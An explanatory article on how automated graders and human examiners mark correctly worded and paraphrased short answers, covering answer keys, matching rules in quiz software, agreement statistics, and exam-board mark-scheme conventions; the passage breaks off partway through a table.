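# Answer Keys and Paraphrase: How Automated Graders and Human Markers Treat Correct Short Answers in Different Words

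## Short answers, answer keys and the two kinds of marking error

A short-answer question asks students to reply in their own words, in anything from one word to a few sentences, and markers judge the content and ignore the style. Teachers and exam boards rely heavily on these questions, and researchers have been building programs to mark them for decades. Marking is difficult because a student can give a correct answer in words that nobody wrote down in advance. Whether that answer earns credit depends on how the program or person judges if two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

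A biology question for 16-year-olds in Britain asked for two ways in which asexual reproduction in plants differs from sexual reproduction. The examiners' list of acceptable answers included "can be done at any time". One student wrote "you do not have to wait until spring", which shares no words with that entry. Sukkarieh, Pulman and Raikes (2005) report in *Automatic marking of short free text responses* that the human marker worked out what the student meant and gave the mark. The three researchers were building a marking program for a Cambridge exam board. In *Auto-marking* (2003), their first account of the project, they had warned that a program unable to infer "any time" from such an answer would give it 0.

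The examiners' list is an answer key, the set of answers that a grader accepts as correct. A biology teacher reads each entry as shorthand for an idea, while a simple program can only compare its characters with the student's. A reference answer is a model answer that a grader compares with the student's. Exam boards give their human markers a fuller document called a mark scheme, which sets out what earns credit, what does not, and how many marks each point carries.

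Pulman and Sukkarieh (2005), in *Automatic Short Answer Marking*, reproduce the marking scheme for a three-mark question on how blood vessels reduce heat loss when the body gets too cold. The scheme lists four points, which are vasoconstriction (the narrowing of the vessels), an explanation of it, less blood flowing near the skin, and less heat escaping. Any three earn full marks. The scheme gives several alternatives for the last point, including less radiation and less conduction, but a student who writes both still gets only one mark for them. Some schemes also list answers that markers should reject. Sukkarieh, Pulman and Raikes (2004) point out in *Auto-marking 2* that a wrong statement can cancel a right one, for instance when a student hedges by giving two contradictory answers.

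### The families of automated grader

Exact matching gives credit only when the answer is identical to an entry in the key after simple clean-up, such as ignoring capitalization. It goes back to the computer-based courses of the 1960s.

Pattern matching gives credit when an answer fits a rule about required words, synonyms, spelling, order or negation. Most of the pioneering systems for short answers date from about 2000 to 2012, including the Oxford program that Sukkarieh, Pulman and Raikes built. Writing the rules for a new question took a developer about a day and a half and required about 200 answers that people had already marked.

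Similarity scoring measures how close a student's answer is in meaning to the reference answer and converts that measurement into a mark. Researchers began using it for short answers in the early 2000s and still use it. In *Survey and Analysis for the Challenges in Computer Science to the Automation*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues reviewed 57 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that comparing vectors, the lists of numbers that represent texts, was still the most popular way to measure similarity.

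A classifier trained on marked answers can mark new ones without a key. Developers give it a few hundred or a few thousand answers with their human marks, and a learning algorithm finds features that go with high marks. Pulman and Sukkarieh tried several such algorithms in 2005. For one question, an algorithm learned to mark an answer correct if it contained the word "shiver", which was all the mark scheme required. From about 2019, developers built better classifiers on BERT, a language model that has already learned a good deal about words in general before anyone trains it to mark.

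Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs) to mark short answers. These models are trained on large amounts of text and take their instructions in words. The instructions usually include a reference answer or a rubric (a scoring guide), and sometimes a few marked examples. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) describe the field as moving from specially trained classifiers to LLMs used in this way.

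These families differ mainly in where their knowledge of acceptable wordings comes from. Exact and pattern matching require someone to foresee the wording or write a rule that covers it. A classifier depends on earlier students having written something similar. Similarity scoring and LLMs draw on large bodies of general text, so they are more likely to correctly mark an answer that neither the examiner nor any earlier student thought of.

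### False rejection and false acceptance

A grader can go wrong in two directions. It can mark a correct answer wrong, which is a false rejection, or mark a wrong answer right, which is a false acceptance. Many researchers use the statistical names, false negative and false positive, among them Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*

Loosening a grader usually reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. Another question from the Oxford project, for example, asked what causes two twins to be identical, and the key required the idea that both come from the same fertilised egg. Students expressed this in many ways, including "the egg after fertilisation splits in two" and "one sperm has fertilised an egg that split into two". A loose rule that requires only some form of the words egg, fertilise, split and two, in any order, accepts both of those answers,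 but it also accepts "one sperm split in two and fertilised more than one egg", which is wrong. The developers excluded that answer by requiring "fertilised egg" to form a single noun phrase. Read strictly, their requirement also excludes the correct answer about the sperm, because "fertilised" is a verb there. Right and wrong answers often use the same words, so any rule simple enough to write down will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Sukkarieh and colleagues expected this trade-off to persist in any system that does not fully understand language, and saw no guarantee that a developer could find an acceptable balance for a given use.

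A teacher can also loosen the marking procedure without changing the grader. *Strategies for deploying unreliable AI graders in high-transparency high-stakes exams* describes a university course that used an imperfect grader to mark questions on a mid-term exam worth 10% of the final grade. The paper reports that giving students several attempts could eliminate the false rejections on first attempts but lead to more false acceptances.

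A developer can sometimes reduce one kind of error with little increase in the other. Adding one specific missing wording to a key, for example, lets the program accept correct answers that use it and very few wrong ones. In their 2004 follow-up, Sukkarieh and colleagues wrote patterns for two questions from only 36 and 21 sample answers, and the program's marks matched the examiners' on 81% of new answers. Most of the failures came from unanticipated wordings. Adding those wordings raised the figure to 90%, which somewhat overstates the program's accuracy because the researchers tested it on the same answers that had supplied the additions. A grader that handles meaning better can reduce both errors, but once a developer has chosen a method, the remaining choice is usually how strict to make it.

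How strict a grader should be depends on the harm each error does. Li and colleagues studied students who explained short pieces of Python code in plain English, received an automated mark with feedback, and then tackled slightly altered versions of the same problems. False acceptances harmed learning, largely because students did not notice them. Many skimmed or skipped the feedback once the program had marked them right. False rejections lowered later performance among students who took part by survey, but not among those in interviews, who had to explain their thinking aloud. This was a quasi-experiment in one programming course, so its results need to be treated with caution, but it suggests that lenient grading of homework is less helpful to students than it looks. False rejections matter more in an exam, because they take marks from students who earned them.

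### Agreement, kappa and mean absolute error

In an invented example, a teacher and a program each mark the same 100 answers right or wrong. They agree on accepting 48 and rejecting 38. The teacher alone accepts another 12, and the program alone accepts the other 2.

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the two marks match, here 48 plus 38 out of 100, or 86%. It is simple to understand but easily inflated. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a program that accepts every answer reaches 90%. On one question in the Oxford project, an early classifier matched the examiner on 67% of answers, while giving every answer the most common mark would have matched on 78%.

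Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented example, the teacher accepts 60% of the answers and the program 50%. If their marks were unrelated, both would accept 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the answers and both would reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By one common rule of thumb, 0.40 to 0.75 is fair to good, so this program is near the top of that range.

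If we take the teacher's marks as correct for now, the program rejects 12 of the 60 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 20%, and accepts 2 of the 40 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 5%. Neither the 86% nor the 0.72 shows that one in five students who answered correctly gets no credit. The table compares this strict program with two others, also invented, that disagree with the teacher equally often.

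| Program | Both accept | Teacher only accepts | Program only accepts | Both reject | Agreement | Kappa | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 | 86% | 0.72 | 12/60 (20%) | 2/40 (5%) |
| Even | 48 | 7 | 7 | 38 | 86% | 0.72 | 7/55 (13%) | 7/45 (16%) |
| Lenient | 48 | 2 | 12 | 38 | 86% | 0.72 | 2/50 (4%) | 12/50 (24%) |

A student would notice the difference between these programs at once, but kappa does not reflect it, because swapping the teacher's marks with the program's leaves the result unchanged. Finding out whether a grader is hard on unexpected wording requires the two error rates, or the four counts used to calculate them.

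Mean absolute error, which suits questions worth several marks, is the average size of the gap between the program's mark and the person's. If the person gives 3 and the program gives 2, the gap is 1, just as when the person gives 2 and the program 3. On one-mark questions, all three programs in the table have a mean absolute error of 0.14, so this measure doesn't show the direction of the error either. Keeping the sign when averaging would show it, since the strict program gives 0.10 marks too few per answer on average and the lenient one 0.10 too many. The number of marks available also matters, because an error of half a mark is serious on a one-mark question and minor on a ten-mark one.

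For such questions, researchers often report a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones. In the quadratic version, a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a benchmark that brings together 14 sets of marked essays and short answers, uses quadratic weighted kappa as its main measure of agreement and also reports mean absolute error.

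### Why the yardstick is a human mark

All these measures compare the program with a person. There is little else to compare it with, because whether a free answer deserves credit is a judgement, and in a public exam an examiner's judgement is the one that counts. Ofqual (2026), the regulator of exams in England, restated in January that using AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark does not comply with its regulations. Researchers also use human marks as the standard. Seuti and Ray Choudhury treat the human scores in all 14 datasets as the "ground truth", and Gurin Schleifer and colleagues do the same with the marks of a single expert in biology education.

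There is a decent case for the practice. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues had a second expert mark the same 304 answers. On average, the second expert's marks were closer to the first's than those of a trained classifier or three LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models of late 2025. So the first expert's marks reflected more than personal preference. However, the two experts had marked together in an earlier round, so some of their agreement may come from shared habits.

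Still, a human mark can be wrong. When Sukkarieh, Pulman and Raikes tested their program on nine biology questions, its marks matched the examiner's on 85.0% of answers on average. The match rate rose to 92.8% when they compared the program with the marks the examiner would have given by following the mark scheme consistently. On one question it rose from 76.4% to 93.4%. On these figures, about half of the program's apparent errors were the examiner's lapses. I would not rely on the exact share, because the researchers do not report who worked out the consistent marks, and a developer who knows the program's rules would not be a neutral judge.

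Examiners also make both kinds of error. For *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues had experienced examiners mark real exam scripts for Ofqual and then discuss the answers on which their marks differed. One biology student had written that the blood "vasoconstricts". Only blood vessels do that, but some examiners spotted the keyword and gave the mark, a false acceptance of the sort that people usually blame on software. Other disagreements involved no mistake. When a student wrote "mindset" and the mark scheme required "psychological effects", some examiners accepted the answer as close enough and others did not, and Morin and colleagues consider both views legitimate. The researchers chose scripts that schools had sent back for review, so these cases illustrate how marking goes wrong but are little evidence of how often it does.

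Exam boards still need a single mark, so they give the principal examiner the authority to set a "definitive mark" for each sample answer in advance, and the other examiners learn to match it.

Errors in the teacher's marks affect the error rates calculated for the program. The strict program rejected 12 of the 60 answers that the teacher accepted. If the teacher was wrong to accept 4 of those 12 but marked everything else correctly, then only 56 answers were correct and the program wrongly rejected 8 of them. Its false rejection rate falls from 20% to 14%, although its marks have not changed. Correcting the teacher's errors can just as easily raise the rate, because a correct answer that both the teacher and the program reject is initially counted as an agreement.

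A few answers are too ambiguous for even the best marker to judge. Sukkarieh and colleagues found that a student had written "miosis" in a biology exam, which is one letter short of both "mitosis" and "meiosis". These are different kinds of cell division, and the spelling doesn't show which one the student meant.

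## Exact matching and the correct answers it rejects

Exact matching involves no judgement of meaning during marking, so its errors come from how the program cleans up an answer and what the teacher put in the key.

### From typed answer to mark

Suppose the key has one entry, "mitochondria", and a student types "The Mitochondria." with capital letters and a full stop. A typical program works as follows:

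1. Change capitals to lower case, which gives "the mitochondria."
2. Delete punctuation, which removes the full stop.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the". Some programs skip this step.
4. Reduce repeated spaces to one and trim the ends.
5. Split the text at the spaces into a list of words, here the single word "mitochondria".
6. Look for the same list among the entries in the key, and give the mark if it is there.

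This student gets the mark. One who types the singular, "mitochondrion", doesn't, unless the teacher has listed that too.

Researchers who test question-answering software use nearly the same routine. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced 100,000 questions about passages of text, contains an early version. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on language models, also applies the routine.

Each clean-up step makes some different answers identical, which causes errors when the difference matters. Deleting articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so exact matching treats the two as the same answer. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of Indonesian nutrition questions, 67 of the 911 reference answers contain a standalone "a". Deleting punctuation can turn 1.5 into 15 and −3 into 3. Ignoring capitals merges Co (cobalt) with CO (carbon monoxide). According to Pearson's *What counts as a right answer?*, the company's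 Mastering homework software usually ignores capitals in text but not in chemical formulae. Exact matching can therefore produce false acceptances, although most of its errors are false rejections.

### Containment and token-level F1

Containment is a looser rule that gives credit when the key phrase appears anywhere in the answer as an unbroken run of words, so "I think it is the mitochondria" now passes. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, used containment to mark a language model's answers to reading questions. An answer could be up to five times as long as the reference answer or 15 words longer, whichever allowed more. Without a limit, a model could have got the mark by copying out the whole passage.

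The length limit does not exclude negated answers, such as "It is not the mitochondria", or answers that name two options, such as "the mitochondria or the nucleus", because both contain the key phrase. Containment also allows students to add words to the key phrase but not to leave any out.

Token-level F1 measures how many words the answer and the reference share, in any order (a token is, roughly, a word). It combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the student's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the student's answer. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

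F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

For a question about what the cell membrane does, the seven-word reference answer might be "controls what enters and leaves the cell". One student writes "it regulates which substances pass in and out", which is correct but shares only the word "and" with the reference. This answer has eight words, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (8 + 7) = 2/15, or about 0.13. Another student writes "controls what enters and leaves the nucleus", which is wrong. It shares six of its seven words with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 6 / (7 + 7) = 12/14, or about 0.86.

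To turn these scores into marks, the teacher has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that earns credit. The program accepts the correct answer only if the threshold is 0.13 or less and rejects the wrong one only if it is above 0.86, so no threshold marks both correctly. At 0.1 the program accepts both answers, at 0.9 it rejects both, and from 0.2 to 0.8 it gets both wrong, including at the 0.8 that Alves and Vermeersch used.

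F1 gives every word the same weight, so although one word makes the second student's answer wrong, the other six still give it a high score. Ignoring common words such as "and" and "the" does not help much, because the correct answer then shares no words with the reference and scores 0, while the wrong one still scores 0.75. F1 also ignores word order. "What enters and leaves controls the cell" uses the same seven words as the reference and scores a perfect 1.0, though it makes no biological sense.

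A teacher can add more reference answers, and the program then keeps the student's highest score against any of them. With "regulates which substances pass in and out" as a second reference, the first student's score rises to 14/15, and a threshold of 0.9 would separate this pair. But a third student who writes "it decides what gets through the membrane" still scores only 0.29. Extra references help with wordings that someone has thought of, and they can never lower the score of a wrong answer because the program keeps the highest score. When Alves and Vermeersch marked the same set of answers against an average of 1.7 references per question instead of one, the share marked correct rose from 74% to 81%.

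### What Moodle, Canvas and Google Forms do by default

Teachers mostly meet these rules in quiz software. On the learning platform Moodle, according to its *Short-Answer question type* page, a typed answer must match one of the teacher's accepted answers exactly unless the teacher uses asterisks, each of which stands for any run of characters. The teacher also chooses whether capitals matter. In the documentation's example, the entry fuel*oxygen accepts "fuel, oxygen" and "fuel & oxygen" but also "fuel but not oxygen". Moodle also treats straight and curly apostrophes as different characters, and students taking language quizzes have complained about this.

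Canvas, another learning platform, has two quiz tools with different rules. The older one, Classic Quizzes, ignores capitals but otherwise requires the answer exactly as the teacher typed it. Instructure's *How do I create a Fill-in-the-Blank quiz question?* warns that even extra spaces in the key must match, and that teachers may need to restore marks by hand when a valid answer is not in the key.

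Canvas' *How do I create a Fill in the Blank question in New Quizzes?* describes five matching rules in the newer tool, New Quizzes. The teacher can require an exact match, list several correct answers, accept any answer that contains the key, accept a "close enough" spelling, or write a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. The guide does not name a default, but it is "contains" according to a reply to denver1 in the Canvas user forum thread *fill in the blank text match default selection*. That rule allows extra words but is case-sensitive, so if the key is "panda", "It's a panda" is marked right and "Panda" is marked wrong. The rule would also accept "It's not a panda".

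Google Forms marks a short answer automatically if the teacher supplies a key. Google's *Set up quiz grading options*, a guide for developers, states that the answer must match the key exactly, and Google's *Class CorrectAnswers* adds that a key can list several answers, any of which is accepted. Neither document mentions an allowance for differences in capitals or spaces.

Three of these four tools therefore use exact matching by default. A teacher who types in one correct answer and saves the question gets the strictest marking available, probably without meaning to.

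### Why correct answers miss the key

Exact matching can reject a correct answer because of its punctuation or spacing. VCC's *Why is my Student's Correct Quiz Answer Marked "Incorrect?"*, a college help page, tells teachers to check first for a full stop at the end of the student's answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested programs that check the answers of AI models. In one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answers that it was supposed to handle.

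Numbers and units have many correct forms. *Quasar* (2017), a collection of questions for testing search software, reports that human testers lost credit for typing "0" where the key had "zero". In *PoTRE* (2026), a paper on AI reasoning, exact matching rejected 7/5 because the key had 1.4. A program can avoid these errors by comparing values instead of characters. In Pearson's example, a student who submits 2000mV gets full credit when the key has 2V. However, a program that compares values can accept wrong answers if it allows too much leeway. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that mark AI answers, describes one that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more.

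Misspellings are harder to accept safely. *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a test of AI models on school exam questions, notes that exact matching rejects even a minor misspelling of "water". The "close enough" rule in Canvas counts the single-character changes needed to turn the student's answer into the correct one and accepts the answer if there are few enough. But some wrong answers are also only a change or two away from the right one. Mitosis and meiosis are two changes apart, and McGee Wood, Sargeant and Jones found that allowing a single change in an online exam would have accepted "RH-", precisely the wrong answer.

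Exact matching can reject a correct answer when the key has one form of a word and the student uses another. Gaertner, a product manager at the company that makes the Brightspace learning platform, describes a student who answered "Igneous rocks" and got no credit despite having the right concept. She advises teachers to consider listing both singular and plural. Teachers can add abbreviations such as "NYC" for New York City just as easily, if they remember them.

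Even a careful teacher can overlook word order when writing an answer key. Moodle's suggested entries for the question "What does a rocket burn?" give 100% to oxygen*fuel and 50% to any answer containing "fuel". The program works down the list and stops at the first match. If a student writes "fuel and oxygen", the answer doesn't match the first entry because the words are in the other order, so it gets half marks despite being fully correct.

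These small variations multiply. In an open-book test without time pressure, McGee Wood and colleagues found 37 acceptable variants of a single two-word technical answer. Combining the differences among them gave 288 possible variants, not counting misspellings.

Extra words account for many other rejections. *SQuAD* collected answers to each question from at least three people and then marked one person's answers against the others'. Only 77.0% matched exactly, while the average F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from phrases that one person included and another left out, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". These people were picking words out of a passage, so students writing freely would probably match each other less often.

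Tidying the text doesn't help with synonyms, such as "regulates" for "controls" in the membrane question, because the words themselves differ. The key has to contain every acceptable term, and *Comparison between Long-Menu and Open-Ended Questions in computerized medical assessments* names this as the main difficulty for question writers. It recommends wording the question to steer students towards a few possible terms. Exact matching can also reject correct answers that are more specific than the key. In *PoTRE*, it rejected "Aspergillosis" where the key had "Fungal infection". To prevent that, a teacher would have to list every fungal infection that fits.

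The hardest case for an answer key is when the examiner expected a term and the student described the idea in a sentence instead, because nobody can list all the possible descriptions. For example, one student wrote "you do not have to wait until spring" where the key had "can be done at any time".

Rule-based marking programs wrongly reject answers more often than they wrongly accept them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when these programs mark AI answers to mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where answers are more often words than numbers, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. The review also describes an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. AI models write differently from students, so these rates do not carry over to a classroom,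 but wrong rejections are probably still more common than wrong acceptances there.

Grading results also depend heavily on settings that users rarely see. *Where the Verifier Fails* found that two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of cases.

### A word list and human markers on a Japanese residency exam

Lists of accepted terms can work well when a question asks for specific facts. In *Evaluation of a Computer-Based Morphological Analysis Method for Free-Text Responses*, Yokokawa, Shikino and colleagues (2024) compared a word list with human markers on an exam for junior doctors in Japan. The junior doctors watched a five-minute video of a 45-year-old man who had developed a blood clot in the lung after breaking his leg, then wrote a handover note for the doctor taking over his care. The note covered the situation, background, assessment and recommendation in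 up to 100 words each.

Two trained people independently marked each note for 18 items, worth one point each, such as the patient's age, his main complaint, a swollen neck vein and an ultrasound of the heart. Where they differed, a group of four settled the mark. The researchers left out a nineteenth item, the patient's state when he lost consciousness, because they could not reduce it to a list of words.

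The program used a list of accepted words for each item, including some synonyms and different ways of writing numbers. Japanese has no spaces between words, so the program first split each answer into words using several dictionaries. It then gave the point if any word on the list appeared anywhere in the relevant part of the note. This is containment with single terms as the key, so an answer could have extra words around a term and still get the point. The researchers decided in advance to give no points for misspelled terms, because a handover has to be reliable.

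Of 104 responses, 65 were blank or unfinished, which left 39 residents and 18 × 39 = 702 decisions.

| | Program accepts | Program rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 206 | 11 | 217 |
| Humans reject | 3 | 482 | 485 |
| Total | 209 | 493 | 702 |

The program and the human markers agreed on 688 decisions (98.0%), and kappa was about 0.95. Measured against the human marks, the program's false rejection rate was 5.1% (11/217) and its false acceptance rate was 0.6% (3/485). Most of the agreement was on points that residents did not earn, and many of these were presumably easy to decide because the resident had left the item out.

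Yokokawa and colleagues then went back to the 14 disagreements and decided who had been right. The numbers in the left-hand column are theirs.

| No. | What the resident wrote | Accepted only by | Reason for the difference | Researchers sided with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Disturbance of consciousness" | Humans | The list had "loss of consciousness" and "syncope" (fainting) | Program |
| 2, 5 | "Plunged into darkness" | Humans | A description instead of a term | Humans |
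| 3 | "Dimmed vision", misspelled | Humans | Not on the list, and misspelled | Program |
| 4 | "Dimmed vision", spelled correctly | Humans | Not on the list | Humans |
| 6 | A fracture near the right ankle | Program | The human markers missed a listed term | Program |
| 7 | An injured right leg, in a cast | Humans | The list had "fracture" | Program |
| 8, 9 | Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug | Program | The human markers missed a listed term | Program |
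| 10 | "Improved quickly" | Humans | The program split the phrase into separate words | Humans |
| 11 | A swollen neck vein, misspelled | Humans | The human markers overlooked the misspelling | Program |
| 12, 13, 14 | "Echo" or "echography" | Humans | The resident did not name the type of ultrasound | Program |

Of the 11 answers that only the humans accepted, the researchers judged the program right on 7 and the humans right on 4. They attributed the other 3 disagreements, over answers that only the program accepted, to human error. If those judgments are correct, and the program and the humans were right wherever they agreed, then 213 answers deserved the point. The program wrongly rejected 4 of these and wrongly accepted no others, while the humans wrongly rejected 3 and wrongly accepted 7 others.

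Some of those verdicts are debatable, because the researchers judged the answers partly by a list they had drawn up themselves. One resident asked for an echo to evaluate valve motion, and another for an echo to check the ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps. Both can only mean an ultrasound of the heart, and the researchers concede that adding "valve motion" and "EF" to the list could have dealt with such answers. A third answer, a leg in a cast, strongly suggests a fracture. Counting all three as correct would raise the program's false rejections from 4 to 7. The right count depends on whether an examiner should insist on the exact term, and there is a good case for that in a medical handover.

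The amlodipine verdicts are also odd because the list accepted the drug even though the patient in the paper's sample answer takes no medications.

Two of the 18 items produced 8 of the 11 rejections, 5 for the patient's main complaint and 3 for the heart ultrasound. People naturally describe fainting in a sentence, whereas age or sex leaves little room for rewording. An overall error rate of 5% can therefore hide a much higher rate on the few questions whose answers are easy to paraphrase.

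The paper's headline disagreement rate is 7.2%, but 14 disagreements in the table's 702 decisions give a rate of 2.0%. The 7.2% fits a denominator of 195, or 5 questions for each of 39 residents. However, the paper prints that product as 265, and the program marked 18 items per resident. The 2.0% is the better figure for how often the two disagreed on a point.

Yokokawa and colleagues conclude that the program's marking was comparable to the humans', partly because a statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. With only 39 residents, such a test could easily miss a real difference, so the individual disagreements are more informative. These disagreements all come from volunteers writing about one patient, and the researchers call their work a pilot study.

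They also point out that the program cannot detect negation, so a resident who wrote "no heart murmur" would get the point for finding one. This weakness caused none of the 14 disagreements.

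## When a differently worded answer counts as the same answer

Rejecting "you do not have to wait until spring" is a mistake only if the answer deserved the mark. Most teachers would say that it did, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The question tests a particular piece of knowledge.
2. The student's answer expresses that knowledge.
3. The wording is not part of what the question tests.
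4. Therefore the answer earns the mark.

The argument has a gap, because a student can express the right idea and then contradict it. Sukkarieh and colleagues give the example of an answer stating that identical twins have the same chromosomes but different DNA. The examiners' key includes "same chromosomes", but the rest of the answer is wrong. So the argument also needs the premise that nothing else in the answer cancels the mark. Once that premise is added, a marker who refuses credit for a paraphrase has to deny one of the premises, and is sometimes right to do so.

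### What the question tests and what the answer shows

It is not always clear what knowledge a question tests. A 2025 biology exam for 18-year-olds in England asked about a 10-minute delay in an experiment on how shrimps respond to light. *A-level Biology 7402/2 Paper 2 Mark scheme* (2025), from AQA, one of the country's main exam boards, gives a mark for explaining that the delay lets the shrimps "acclimatise". A student who writes that they can "get used to the conditions" understands the method but may not know the word. That answer would be incomplete if the question were partly about vocabulary, but AQA treats it as a question about method and accepts the paraphrase.

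Boards settle some of these points only after students have sat the exam. AQA describes its mark scheme as "a working document" and often develops it in response to what students wrote. Adding a correct wording that nobody foresaw seems much easier to defend than making the scheme stricter, which would invite the serious objection that examiners were deciding what the question tested after the exam.

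Whether an answer expresses the knowledge is harder to judge, because the marker sees only the words. A marker who knows the subject well can read a vague answer as correct without noticing that they filled in the missing part themselves. It helps to check whether a student with a common misunderstanding would write the same thing. On the AQA paper, students could earn a mark by explaining that respiration increases at higher temperatures. AQA rejects the similar phrase "more energy used in respiration". Respiration releases energy for the cell, but many students believe that it uses energy up, and they could write the same phrase.

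Cambridge International, an exam board used by schools around the world, has a notation for answers that could go either way. In its *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*, "b.o.d." stands for "benefit of doubt" and marks an answer that is not wholly satisfactory but that the teacher thinks has done enough. The notation makes the doubt explicit but leaves the decision to the individual teacher.

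Testing theory supports the premise that wording is not part of the test. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as what people can justifiably infer from a score. The knowledge or skill a test is meant to measure is called the construct, and differences in scores caused by anything else are called construct-irrelevant variance, a term closely associated with Messick's work. Suppose two students both know that plants can reproduce asexually at any time of year, but only the one who happens to use the examiners' phrase gets the mark. The difference between their scores then reflects luck or memory for phrases, and it would be a mistake to infer that one knows more biology than the other.

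Generous marking can cause the same problem. If a marker gives credit for keywords, a student who has memorised the right phrases scores higher than one who understands just as little but has memorised fewer. Crediting paraphrase makes scores more valid only when the marker can tell a correct idea in unusual words from a wrong one in familiar words.

### Same meaning, more specific, more general or only implied

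For their marking program, Sukkarieh and colleagues sorted the acceptable wordings for each question into groups, with one mark for each group. "Only one parent" and "just one parent" went into the same group because they convey the same message. The researchers called these groups equivalence classes, a term from mathematics. If one answer is equivalent to another, the second must also be equivalent to the first. But with many answers that examiners credit, either the answer implies the key or the key implies the answer, but not both.

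Two answers are equivalent in meaning when each implies the other. In a question on a drug trial, AQA gives the same mark for saying that the researchers treated only males as for saying that they treated no females. Equivalence is harder to judge when a small change in form alters the meaning. For a genetics question with the answer 1/8, AQA accepts "12.5%" and "1 in 8" but rejects "1 : 8". Although "1 : 8" looks much more like 1/8 than "12.5%" does, as a ratio it means one chance in favour for every eight against, which is 1 in 9. The difference matters because the question asks for a probability. If it had asked only whether the outcome was likely or unlikely, any of these forms would have shown that the student knew the answer.

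An answer that is more specific than the key includes everything in the key, but the detail it adds can be wrong. One AQA question gives marks for heating a sample and weighing it until its mass stops changing, the usual way to remove the water. A student can name any temperature and still get the mark for heating. But AQA rejects "burn", even though burning heats the sample, because it also destroys the material the student is supposed to weigh. Burning could be the right method in a question about measuring how much energy the sample contains. Human markers and automated graders therefore need to check the added detail against the purpose of the question.

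A more general answer leaves out something in the key. AQA gives a mark for stating that nerve impulses slow down, and tells markers to ignore "signals" and "messages" in place of "impulses". An impulse is an electrical event in a nerve cell, while "signal" could also refer to the chemicals that pass between cells. Students at this level should know the difference, but a teacher who asks 10-year-olds how the brain tells a hand to move would probably be happy with "signals".

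Examiners marking 16-year-olds' biology answers for the Oxford project were more lenient about fertilisation. Sukkarieh and colleagues found that they seemed to accept "the sperm reached the egg". Strictly, this is not fertilisation, because a sperm can reach an egg without fusing with it. The imprecision hardly matters in a question about where identical twins come from, but an answer to a question about what fertilisation is would need to mention fusion.

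The most difficult answers imply a point without stating it. The question about asexual reproduction in plants asks for two differences, and the key lists "no fertilisation" and "does not need 2 gametes" (sperm and eggs are gametes) as separate points. A student might answer "don't have sperm or egg". This more or less states the point about gametes, and the absence of fertilisation follows from it. One mark seems right, because giving both would reward one idea twice. Markers who accepted implied points would also struggle to know where to stop, since almost any true statement in biology implies several others. If the question had asked for only one difference, the marker would not have needed to decide which point the student had made.

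Cambridge International's physics marking notation shows whether a student must write a point down to earn the mark. M and B marks require the point to appear in the answer. A C mark is available even if the student never writes the point down, provided that later working shows they must have known it. For example, a student who puts the right numbers into an equation can get a C mark for the equation without writing it out. The same step, left unwritten, can therefore earn credit in one question and lose it in another, depending on whether the examiner wanted the result or the reasoning.

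### When only the exact word will do

Some questions test the wording itself. In a French vocabulary quiz, "an animal that barks" is a true description of a *chien* but gets no marks if the teacher asked for the English word. In a spelling test, a recognisable misspelling of "necessary" is wrong. Questions that ask for a technical term are similar. The answer to one AQA question is "homeostasis", meaning the way the body keeps its internal conditions steady. Under the comments beside it, markers accept "homeostatic" and several misspellings, but no description of the process. Cambridge International marks the strictest cases "c.a.o.", for "correct answer only".

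A key can require a particular term but allow different spellings of it. Another AQA question asks students to identify a Schwann cell, which wraps around a nerve fibre. The board accepts "shwan", "scwan", "scwaan" and phonetic spellings generally, but rejects "swan". Software that counts letter changes could not apply this rule reliably. "Swan" is three changes away from "Schwann", but so is "shwon", which is close to how many English speakers pronounce the name and would presumably earn the mark. AQA's general instructions withhold credit for a phonetic spelling only if it might be confused with another technical term. "Swan" is not a technical term, so the examiners had to rule it out separately.

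Some teachers would insist on technical terms even in explanation questions, because the terms make distinctions that everyday words blur, and students who never have to use them may never learn them. Teaching the terms is a reasonable aim for a course, but a weak reason to refuse a mark on a particular question. AQA accepts "weight" for "mass" in the question about drying a sample. Physics teachers take great care to separate the two, but the distinction doesn't affect the method when the sample is on a laboratory balance. An examiner who wants a technical term can ask for it with an instruction such as "name the process". Without that instruction, students who give a good explanation in plain words can't know that they are losing a mark, and markers may disagree about whether they should lose it, as tutors have over "molten rock" and "magma".

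### How exam boards write flexibility into rules

An exam board needs many markers to make the same decision about the same answer, so it writes down much of this judgement in advance. The AQA paper has a column of comments beside the expected answers, and most of them use one of a few fixed terms.

| Term | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The wording earns the mark | "Fewer are eaten" for a lower risk from predators |
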